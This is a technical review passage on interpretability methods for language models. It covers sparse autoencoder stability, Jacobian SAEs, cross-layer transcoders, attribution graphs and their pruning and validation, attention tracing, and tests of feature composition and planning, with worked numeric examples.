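If a graph describes the model, retraining the SAEs should give a graph with equivalent content. Li trained six pairs of TopK SAEs on the same two layers of Pythia-70M, changing the random seed each time. The features differed so much between runs that pairing each feature with at most one from the other run reproduced only 0.22 of the graph, measured by the squared size of its entries, where 1 would be perfect.

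Li then wrote each feature's vectors as a combination of up to 32 vectors from the other run, which raised the score to 0.57. The score was 0.85 for the part of the graph that connects active features. The two runs therefore contain much of the same information about how the layer transforms activations, but divide it among their features differently.

That score of 0.85 uses all the second run's features, active or not. When Li kept only the active ones, as researchers normally do when they draw a graph, the score fell to 0.47. Most of the missing information was in features just below the cutoff. Restoring the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11 per cent.

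Even two runs that began with identical weights but saw the training data in a different order showed a similar drop, from 0.85 to 0.51. All these graphs describe the same layer of the same model, so the differences come from the SAEs. An edge may appear in one graph and not another only because a feature narrowly made the top k in one of them.

### Training for sparse connections

Ordinary SAE training makes few features active at a time but does nothing to limit the connections between them. A feature in an MLP layer's output may depend a little on every active feature in its input, which makes for a graph with too many edges to interpret. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, address this by training two SAEs together, one on the MLP's input and one on its output, with an added penalty on the connections:

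loss = reconstruction error of both SAEs + (λ/k²) · Σ|Jᵢⱼ|

Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j, and the table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian. The penalty favours dictionaries in which most of these derivatives are close to zero. With 32,000 features in each SAE, the full table would have about a billion entries for every token. But both SAEs use TopK, so only the k × k entries between active features matter, which is 1,024 entries when k = 32. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

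The resulting connections were much sparser than those between ordinary SAEs, while reconstruction was only slightly worse and interpretability scores were similar. Farnik and colleagues also found that the function from input features to output features was close to linear, so the derivatives also give a reasonable estimate of the effects of larger changes.

The penalty encourages sparse graphs, so a sparse result could reflect the training objective more than the model. To check this, Farnik and colleagues applied the method to models with randomised weights, where the connections remained considerably denser than in trained models. This suggests that training gives the model some structure that the method can detect. It does not show that the model relies on each remaining edge, and two dictionaries with equally sparse connections could still divide the same computation differently. The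 method also covers only one MLP layer at a time, so it does not by itself produce a graph from the prompt to the output.

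## Attribution graphs built on a replacement model

Gradient methods estimate effects in the original model, and the estimates fail where the model responds nonlinearly. Attribution graphs avoid this by replacing the model's MLP layers with transcoders, which lets researchers calculate every edge exactly. But the edges describe the replacement model, so researchers have to test separately whether the original model works the same way.

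### Linking features through an MLP layer

Suppose that one SAE has a "Texas" feature before an MLP layer and another has an "Austin" feature after it. Let T and C be the strengths of "Texas" and of a "capital" feature, and let the layer have two neurons:

n₁ = max(0, T)  
n₂ = max(0, T + 2C − 2)

If the strength of "Austin" is n₁ + n₂, its response to "Texas" depends on "capital". At T = 1 and C = 0, only the first neuron is on, and a small increase in T raises "Austin" by the same amount. At T = 1 and C = 1, both neurons are on, and the same increase raises "Austin" by twice as much. Real SAE features combine very many neurons, as Dunefsky and colleagues noted, so the link between two features can differ from prompt to prompt.

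A transcoder replaces these neurons with features. Each feature has an encoder vector e, along which it reads the layer's input, and a decoder vector d, along which it writes to the layer's output. A feature s in one layer then adds

aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

to the score of a feature t in a later layer. Here aₛ is the strength of s, and the score is the value of t before the selection rule. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes this as a clean split between an activation that depends on the input and a connection that does not. The selection rule inside each feature is still nonlinear, but everything between one feature's strength and the next feature's score is now a plain sum.

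This formula covers signals that stay at one token position. To reach another position, a signal has to pass through attention. Each attention head first computes an attention pattern, which sets how much each position draws on itself and on earlier positions. This query-key (QK) part is nonlinear. The output-value (OV) part then moves information according to the pattern, and is linear for a fixed pattern. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) therefore combines transcoders with the OV part to get a graph that is strictly linear for a given prompt, and interprets the important attention patterns afterwards.

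### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed this approach further in *Circuit Tracing*. They use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) is the output of that layer's MLP, the CLT computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))  
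ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k = 1, …, ℓ

The first line gives the strengths of the features that read at layer ℓ. The second rebuilds the MLP's output from those features and all earlier ones. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where the first sum runs over layers, the second runs over all features, and dᵢ joins all of feature i's decoder vectors into one. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong feature costs little more than a moderately strong one. The penalty therefore acts more like a count of active features than the L1 penalty does. Including the length of dᵢ prevents training from evading the penalty by shrinking a feature's strength and lengthening its decoders.

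Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) write to many layers because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. Per-layer transcoders, which have a separate dictionary for each MLP, need a new feature at each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in layer 1. Collapsing the path makes the graph easier to read, but a CLT may also skip steps that the model takes.

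Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 per cent. Training takes a lot of compute because every feature needs a decoder for each later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

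### Full and local replacement models

The full replacement model substitutes the CLT's reconstruction for every MLP output. Attention works as usual, but each layer receives activations that contain the errors of earlier layers, while the CLT was trained only on activations from the original model. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50 per cent of cases. The test excluded the easiest tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

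A model whose outputs differ from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream before each layer at their values on that prompt, and add the CLT's error term at every position and layer. The local replacement model then reproduces all the original's activations and outputs exactly.

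This match is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism. Suppose an MLP computes x² and a transcoder predicts 2x. On a prompt where x = 3, the MLP's output is 9, the prediction is 6 and the error term is 3, so the local replacement computes 2x + 3.

| Input | Original, x² | Local replacement, 2x + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, the value on the prompt | 9 | 9 |
| 4, after a perturbation | 16 | 11 |

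The error term makes the two agree at x = 3. A transcoder with no features would do just as well on this test, since the error term would be the whole output, 9. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the models are identical only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. *Circuit Tracing* compares the local replacement to a Taylor approximation, but a first-order Taylor approximation would also have the right slope at x = 3, which is 6. The local replacement guarantees only the value, and its slope here is 2.

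### Calculating an edge

An attribution graph has nodes for the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from s to t is

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

where wₛₜ is the virtual weight, the amount that one unit of s adds to the score of t. For a CLT, it adds up the effects of everything s writes before the layer where t reads:

wₛₜ = Σ dₛ(ℓ) · J(ℓ) · eₜ

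J(ℓ) is the linear map from layer ℓ to the place where t reads, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads.

Suppose that the "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 at the word "Dallas". Its decoder vectors are (0.6, 0.1) for the output of layer 1 and (0.4, −0.1) for the output of layer 2. A "say Austin" feature in layer 3, at the end of the prompt, has the encoder vector (1, 0.5). The only route between the two features is an attention head in layer 3 that gives the "Dallas" position a weight of 0.5 and passes vectors on unchanged. The decoder vectors add up to (1, 0), and the dot product of that sum with the encoder vector is 1. The virtual weight is therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and multiplying it by the strength of "Texas" gives an edge of 2 × 0.5 = 1.

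One backward pass from t, with every nonlinear step held fixed, gives all the edges into t. The compute needed to build a graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features, and the method avoids the approximation that makes attribution patching unreliable.

### Influence and pruning

Let the rest of the graph be as follows:

| Target | Incoming edges | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | word "Dallas" 1.6, error 0.4 | 2.0 |
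| "say Austin" | "Texas" 1.0, word "capital" 0.6, error 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Output "Austin" | "say Austin" 3.0, "Texas" 1.0, error −1.0 | 3.0 |

To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total of the absolute values entering the same target. "Texas" then accounts for 0.5 of the input to "say Austin". The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output. If N is the table of shares, the influences of all nodes on one another are

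N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

In the example, this gives:

| Node | Calculation | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| "Texas" | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Word "Dallas" | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Error entering the output | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Word "capital" | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Error entering "say Austin" | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Error entering "Texas" | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.10 |

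The error entering the output counts as 0.20 even though it works against "Austin", because the absolute values discard the signs.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains two scores that measure how much of the graph runs through features. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the words of the prompt rather than from error nodes. Here it is 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58. The completeness score is the average share of a node's inputs that don't come from errors, weighted by the node's influence. It is 0.80 here because errors supply a fifth of the input to every target. The replacement score is lower because error contributions accumulate along a path.

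Pruning sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones, up to 80 per cent of the total. The influences above add up to 2.10. "Say Austin", "Texas" and "Dallas" account for 71 per cent of that, and the next node is dropped because it would take the total to 81 per cent. The pruned graph is a chain from "Dallas" to "Austin" with a shortcut from "Texas" to the output. It omits "capital", a word the model would need to answer correctly. If the removed nodes count as errors, the replacement score falls to 0.40 and completeness to 0.71.

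A second step prunes the edges in the same way, with a default threshold of 98 per cent. On real prompts, the two steps typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For one prompt about an acronym, the default settings left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a stricter node threshold left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58. A finished diagram depends partly on the researcher's judgement as well as the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and after pruning they group similar features by hand into "supernodes", such as three features for different uses of the word "digital".

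On a sample prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. Completeness was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. On an analogy between capitals, paths from the prompt to the output averaged 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Across the evaluation prompts, switching to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change.

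A high replacement score does not show that the features are good units of explanation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph that uses all the model's own neurons scores 1.0 because it has no reconstruction error. The score is therefore informative only alongside the number of active units. The paper found that GemmaScope transcoders scored higher than a similar number of neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token, but that TopK transcoders did not.

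### Tools for other models

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source version of the method that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It needs only a prompt, whereas the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues need a set of prompts and a measure of the behaviour. By default, it explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95 per cent of the probability. Users can choose another target, such as the difference between two tokens' logits, and can intervene on the features they find.

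The tool also runs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. In a 2025 review with researchers from several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath counted more than 7,000 graphs generated there and described such graphs as "execution traces". A single graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but finding a general procedure for addition requires comparing many graphs.

In later work, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds graphs that explain a linear probe's score instead of an output token, which shows which features make a concept detectable. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders to apply the method to Gemma 3 4B, which takes both images and text.

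### Testing the edges on the original model

Testing whether the original model uses the steps in a graph requires interventions. These are harder with CLTs because one feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's output in the original model partly depends on layer 2's. Adding the feature's decoder at both layers then counts some of its effect twice.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with "constrained patching". They choose a range of layers, calculate what each MLP in it would output with the feature changed, then hold the outputs at those values. The original model computes the later layers normally, except that attention patterns stay fixed.

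One test of an attribution graph used the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the matching letters, and from there to "say DAG" features. Setting the features for each word to the negative of their normal strength suppressed the matching letter features. A group of "say DA" features depended on both "Digital" and "Analytics", as the graph predicted.

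These interventions are a lenient test of the graph. They usually change a whole supernode at once, and the reported result comes from the range of layers with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so the tests use negative values. Suppressing "say A" barely affected the output until the multiplier reached −5. The results therefore support the direction of the effects in the graph much better than their size.

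With fixed attention, an intervention also confirms direct edges almost automatically. In the "Austin" example, removing "Texas" lowers the score of "say Austin" by 2 × 0.5 = 1, which follows from the same vectors that defined the edge. If the patched range ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input, agreement is guaranteed. The intervention does test whether the change in "say Austin" has the predicted effect on later features and the output, because those effects depend on the original model's MLPs.

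In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the relative change in later features. The Spearman correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the effect of ablating it was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graph ranks effects roughly correctly. But the correlation includes pairs with direct edges, for which some agreement is automatic. It also compares only absolute sizes, so it could count as agreement a case where the graph shows one feature supporting another but ablation shows suppression. Influence on the output also predicted the effects of ablation better than direct edges or activation strength did.

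The most demanding test compares the local replacement model with the original as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 alone implies an error of at least 0.36 (1 − 0.8²), so most of the mismatch after one layer is in direction.

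Errors compound over further layers, and they grow much faster in the size of the changes than in their direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed rescaling factors cause this, because the original model adjusts these factors after a perturbation and the local replacement model cannot. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately but were slightly less faithful in the direction of the changes and worse in their size. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. A path between neighbouring layers therefore has better support than one that runs through most of the model.

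### Why the model attended to a word

Fixing the attention patterns makes the edges linear, but the graph then cannot explain the patterns. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which are correct but uninformative because they don't show how the model picked that word out of the sentence.

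The same happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B was 1945. The graph linked the letter "B" in the question to the answer "B" but did not show how the model chose that option. A reader can recognise this problem when the main edges only copy a token from the prompt to the output. It is harder to notice when the attention pattern is one of several important steps. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because it acts mainly through attention.

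Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. An attention score comes from multiplying the activation at the position that receives information (the query) with the activation at the position that supplies it (the key). If SAEs write these activations as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

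score = Σ qᵢ kⱼ (uᵢ · W vⱼ) + bias and error terms

Here qᵢ and uᵢ are the strengths and directions of the query features, kⱼ and vⱼ are those of the key features, and W is the head's QK matrix. If a query feature has a strength of 2, a key feature has a strength of 1.5 and their connection through W is 0.4, the pair adds 1.2 to the score. With 100 active features on each side, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions, so Kamath and colleagues list the feature pairs by the size of their contributions.

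Researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge. With 16 heads per layer, a signal can take any of 17 routes through each layer, counting the residual stream. About two trillion routes therefore link two features ten layers apart, even before counting the positions in between. Kamath and colleagues train SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. However, this makes edges through MLPs nonlinear, the problem that transcoders were meant to solve.

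In the "Aunt Sally" case, the heads that copied "Sally" responded partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had moved information from "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues tested this by scaling down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only in the keys of the relevant heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads, possibly because later heads compensated. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

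For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on option B. Kamath and colleagues supported this by steering those features down on B and up on a wrong option. They could not determine how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

A third case shows how much the choice of head can matter. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features at the word "banana" lead to the feature that determines the answer, and these features do not clearly differ in a way that explains the two answers. The difference is that one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it does not. Steering a "yellow" feature down and a "red" feature up, only as queries to these heads, changed "Yes" to "No". An ordinary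 attribution graph would have shown the banana features but not the comparison between the banana and the colour.

The method explains attention scores, but the final attention pattern also depends on how each position's score compares with the others. A head may attend to "Sally" because the score for "Sally" is high or because all the other scores are low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other scores but have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

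Other work looks for better units for describing attention. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* trains transcoders for queries and keys to reconstruct the attention pattern, so that they don't learn features for parts of the activations that have no effect on the pattern. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the QK space into a few interpretable parts and attributes attention scores to them.

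He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the attention layer with thousands of small heads. Only a few of these heads are active at once, and each writes along a single direction. Neuronpedia now offers graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that combine these heads with transcoders and list the feature pairs behind each head's attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the original model further so that its attention becomes sparse.

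### Features that were suppressed

Attribution graphs normally include only active features. This keeps them manageable, but a model's behaviour can also depend on a feature being inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because its "can't answer" features are inactive.

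Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 1.5 from the question format and −2.0 from a "known person" feature. Its score is −0.5, so its strength is zero, and the graph omits both the feature and the −2.0 edge without any sign that they are missing. But the model would have declined to answer without that edge.

The usual remedy is to compare two prompts. Lindsey and colleagues used one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and included features active on either prompt. This works when a researcher already suspects what might have been suppressed, so it loses some of the advantage of a method that needs no hypothesis. *Circuit Tracing* suggests searching for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath still listed identifying important suppressive edges as an open problem.

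### Error nodes and better transcoders

Error nodes at least appear in the graph. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. In one example, a user asks Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph contains features related to refusal but doesn't show what activated them. The CLT's training data probably contained little text of this kind. A researcher can recognise the problem from a low replacement score, or from large error nodes next to the step being studied.

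Zhuo and colleagues tried to reduce these errors in Qwen3 8B. They found that the middle layers are much harder to reconstruct than the first or last ones. With ten active features in each of the 36 layers, a CLT left more than 40 per cent of the variance in layers 15 to 19 unexplained, compared with less than 4 per cent in the last layer. Their method, Cross-Layer TopK, keeps the strongest features across all layers, for a total of 360. After training, layer 16 used about 14 features per token and the last layer used about one.

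| CLT | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, ten per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The two TopK versions make the more informative comparison because they share the same settings and number of active features. In the JumpReLU version, 41 per cent of the features were dead (they had stopped activating), so better training might have improved it. JumpReLU also had a higher replacement score than the simpler TopK version despite worse reconstruction, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. Even in the best version, more than a third of the influence on the output came from error nodes.

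High replacement scores are easier to reach on smaller models. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, use an open-source library for training CLTs and report scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Training a CLT to maximise the replacement score directly gave unstable results, so they optimise reconstruction instead.

Better reconstruction does not always lead to a more complete graph. The review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath reports experiments with skip transcoders, which add a direct linear connection from an MLP's input to its output. Skip transcoders rebuilt GPT-2's activations more accurately than ordinary per-layer transcoders, but their replacement scores were generally no better, perhaps because the connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. Training one set of transcoders further to match GPT-2's output probabilities reduced the divergence between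 the replacement model's outputs and GPT-2's from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

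## Testing how features combine

In the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt, one chain runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital", and both lead to "say Austin". This suggests that the model combines two pieces of information, but the graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test the combination in the original model.

If the original model takes two steps, a feature for the intermediate concept, Texas, should be active on the prompt. Weakening that feature should make "Austin" less likely, and replacing it with a feature for another state, such as California, should change the answer to that state's capital. The swap is the most demanding test because many edits could stop the model from answering "Austin", but few would make it answer "Sacramento".

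### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues grouped and labelled the features before running any interventions, so the results could not influence the labels. They inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strengths. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Interventions can therefore change the place and the kind of answer separately.

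For the swap, Lindsey and colleagues ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a matching group of features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to other places also worked, though features for places that are not US states had to be injected more strongly. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism active on the prompt.

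A memorised link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" cannot explain the answer "Sacramento". However, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route coexists with a shortcut, and the swap does not show how much each contributes. Suppose that the shortcut provides most of the support for "Austin":

Austin = 0.2 × Texas + 0.3 × Dallas  
Sacramento = 0.2 × California

With "Dallas" fixed at 1, different versions of the swap give different answers:

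| "Texas" | "California" | Support for "Austin" | Support for "Sacramento" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Replacing "Texas" with "California" at normal strength leaves "Austin" ahead. Doubling "California" or making "Texas" negative changes the answer to "Sacramento", even though the model normally relies more on the shortcut. A swap is therefore more informative if the researcher reports how strong it had to be to change the answer. Removing "Dallas" while holding "Texas" fixed would isolate the shortcut, which contributes 0.3.

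Lindsey and colleagues also tested a computation with three parts, using prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could change the operation, the word or the output language separately. For example, when they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. They used six times the features' normal strength, although the answer changed at about four times normal. The graph also leaves out an important part of this computation, because the "antonym" features seem to act by changing where the model attends.

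These are examples of the method working well. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Modules for countries and relations

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested composition on a larger set of questions. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital, currency and language of ten countries, for translations of 11 English words into three languages, and for five transformations of eight verbs, such as the past tense or the first letter. The model answered all of these correctly.

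For each prompt, they took the five strongest SAE features at every token in each layer. They linked features in adjacent layers if their strengths correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then removed features that are active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text and treated each remaining connected group as a candidate module.

The correlations come from only a few dozen tokens. If two features are active only on the word "China" in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, whatever they represent. Testing the modules therefore required intervention.

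When asked for China's capital, the model normally gives "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. After Deng and colleagues ablated the China module, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. After they ablated the "capital" module, the top tokens were "the", "China" and "Beijing", none above 12 per cent. As with Dallas, the model still gave the same kind of answer after the place was removed. But the researchers chose the country and relation modules partly by looking for changes like these, so the pattern is not independent evidence.

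Their steering experiments are a better test because they used differently worded questions. In each attempt, they ablated the module for the country, word or relation in the question and amplified the module for another. The attempt succeeded if the model's answer matched the amplified module.

| Task | New country or word | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
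| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

In one case, Deng and colleagues asked the model about China's currency but swapped in the modules for Nigeria and "language". The model answered "English" with a probability of 96 per cent.

If the two substitutions succeeded independently, both would work about 89 per cent of the time for country facts (0.96 × 0.93) and 74 per cent for translation. The actual rates were 90 and 64 per cent. This is a rough comparison of averages, but it suggests that the country modules interfere little with each other and the translation modules interfere more.

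When Deng and colleagues changed only the relation, steering towards a verb's synonym, antonym or past tense failed every time. When they changed the verb as well, steering succeeded 2 per cent of the time for synonyms and never for antonyms or past tense. They point out that a "capital" or "Spanish" module can work by promoting a particular set of tokens, whereas almost any word can be an antonym of something. They suggest that attention heads may carry these relations instead.

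For country facts, using only the single most influential feature for each country and relation lowered the success rates to 83, 83 and 75 per cent. The modules were also fairly specific. Ablating a country-fact module left accuracy at 100 per cent on unrelated country questions and 93 per cent on translation. Ablating verb modules did more general damage, reducing accuracy to between 63 and 73 per cent across the three tasks.

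The edited runs used the SAEs' reconstructions, so they also omitted the error terms. As with any steering, success shows what the modules can do but doesn't establish that the model normally uses them. The results also depend on the dictionary. When Deng and colleagues tried the translation task with transcoders instead of SAEs, steering succeeded only about 27 per cent of the time.

Steering works better with a dictionary trained for it. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used labelled examples to assign one feature to each relation in a version of GPT-2. Swapping these features changed answers to one-step questions as intended in 94.8 per cent of cases. On two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", swaps succeeded four times as often as with a standard SAE. Yang and colleagues note that the match between features and relations comes from the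 training objective and may not reflect the model's own organisation. High steering success can therefore reflect how the dictionary was trained more than how the model normally composes facts.

### Plans as intermediate steps

A model might also use a word it has not yet written as an intermediate concept. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the last word was affected only if they intervened at the line break. In 70 per cent of a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the word whose feature they had activated. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature also changed earlier words in the line to suit "habit". But they found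 features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set two conditions for calling such a representation a plan. It must cause the model to produce the planned word later, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to produce a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning. For example, an "Austin" feature might be active at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" and cause the model to write "Austin" two tokens later. This would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" with or without the feature.

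They tested both conditions on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" if it is about to write "accountant". All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, but only the largest did so for "an", and the two smallest always chose "a".

The graphs contained features for the planned noun. Ablating these features on prompts the model had answered correctly made "an" less likely. Multiplying their strength by five on prompts it had answered incorrectly made "an" more likely, while boosting random features did not. Neither edit had much effect when the correct article was "a", the more common choice.

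A simpler explanation for these results could be that an "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly, because its direction overlaps with the one that produces "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions with every other feature frozen. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planned noun hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, probably the "say an" features that the graph places in between. Freezing the other features tests this route more directly than ablation alone, but freezing them all at once does not isolate the effect of the "say an" features.

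The evidence for planning was weaker for rhymes. In the graphs of the larger models, features for the rhyming sound are active at the end of the first line, and the models attend back to them near the end of the second. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these features and injected features for another rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The largest model's normal accuracy was only 60 per cent, so this is reasonable evidence of forward planning.

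One test for backward planning used lines written with and without steering, with the last word of each removed. The model was then steered towards the new rhyme and completed both versions. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in either case. Steering had changed the earlier words, but there was no clear sign that the new words led up to the rhyme.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the line-break result on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The seven test cases combined these models with different cross-layer transcoders and rhymes. In every case, steering worked at a single position, as in Haiku, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme. Steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

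Finding that an edit works at only one position is also weaker evidence of planning than it seems. Jacopin found that random features, too, usually had their largest effect on their own tokens at the end of the prompt, although these effects were much smaller. An edit at the final position can influence the next token most directly. Only two of the seven cases had effects large enough to change the text, with the injected word reaching probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

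Jacopin then let the models write the whole line. In one set of 720 lines, steering at the line break made the line start with the injected word 703 times but left the rhyme unchanged. Another test used no transcoder, so a gap in the dictionary could not explain its result. Jacopin replaced the whole residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with its values from a similar poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

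Jacopin thinks this limits how far the Haiku result generalises but doesn't refute it, since the models are much smaller. The finding also fits the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen describe. If a model attends to the rhyming word only when it has to produce a rhyme, information about the rhyme doesn't need to pass through the line break.

### Why separate effects need not add up

Two modules can produce the right answer together even if neither changes what the other does. Suppose that the "Nigeria" and "language" modules each add to the logits of several tokens:

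| | "Abuja" | "English" | "Chinese" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nigeria" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "language" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 2 |

"English" wins because it is the only token that both modules promote. The model might work like this, or a later feature might respond specifically to the combination of Nigeria and language. Deng and colleagues' success rates do not distinguish these possibilities. A researcher can do so by running the model with neither module active, with each one alone and with both, then calculating the interaction:

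y(1,1) − y(1,0) − y(0,1) + y(0,0)

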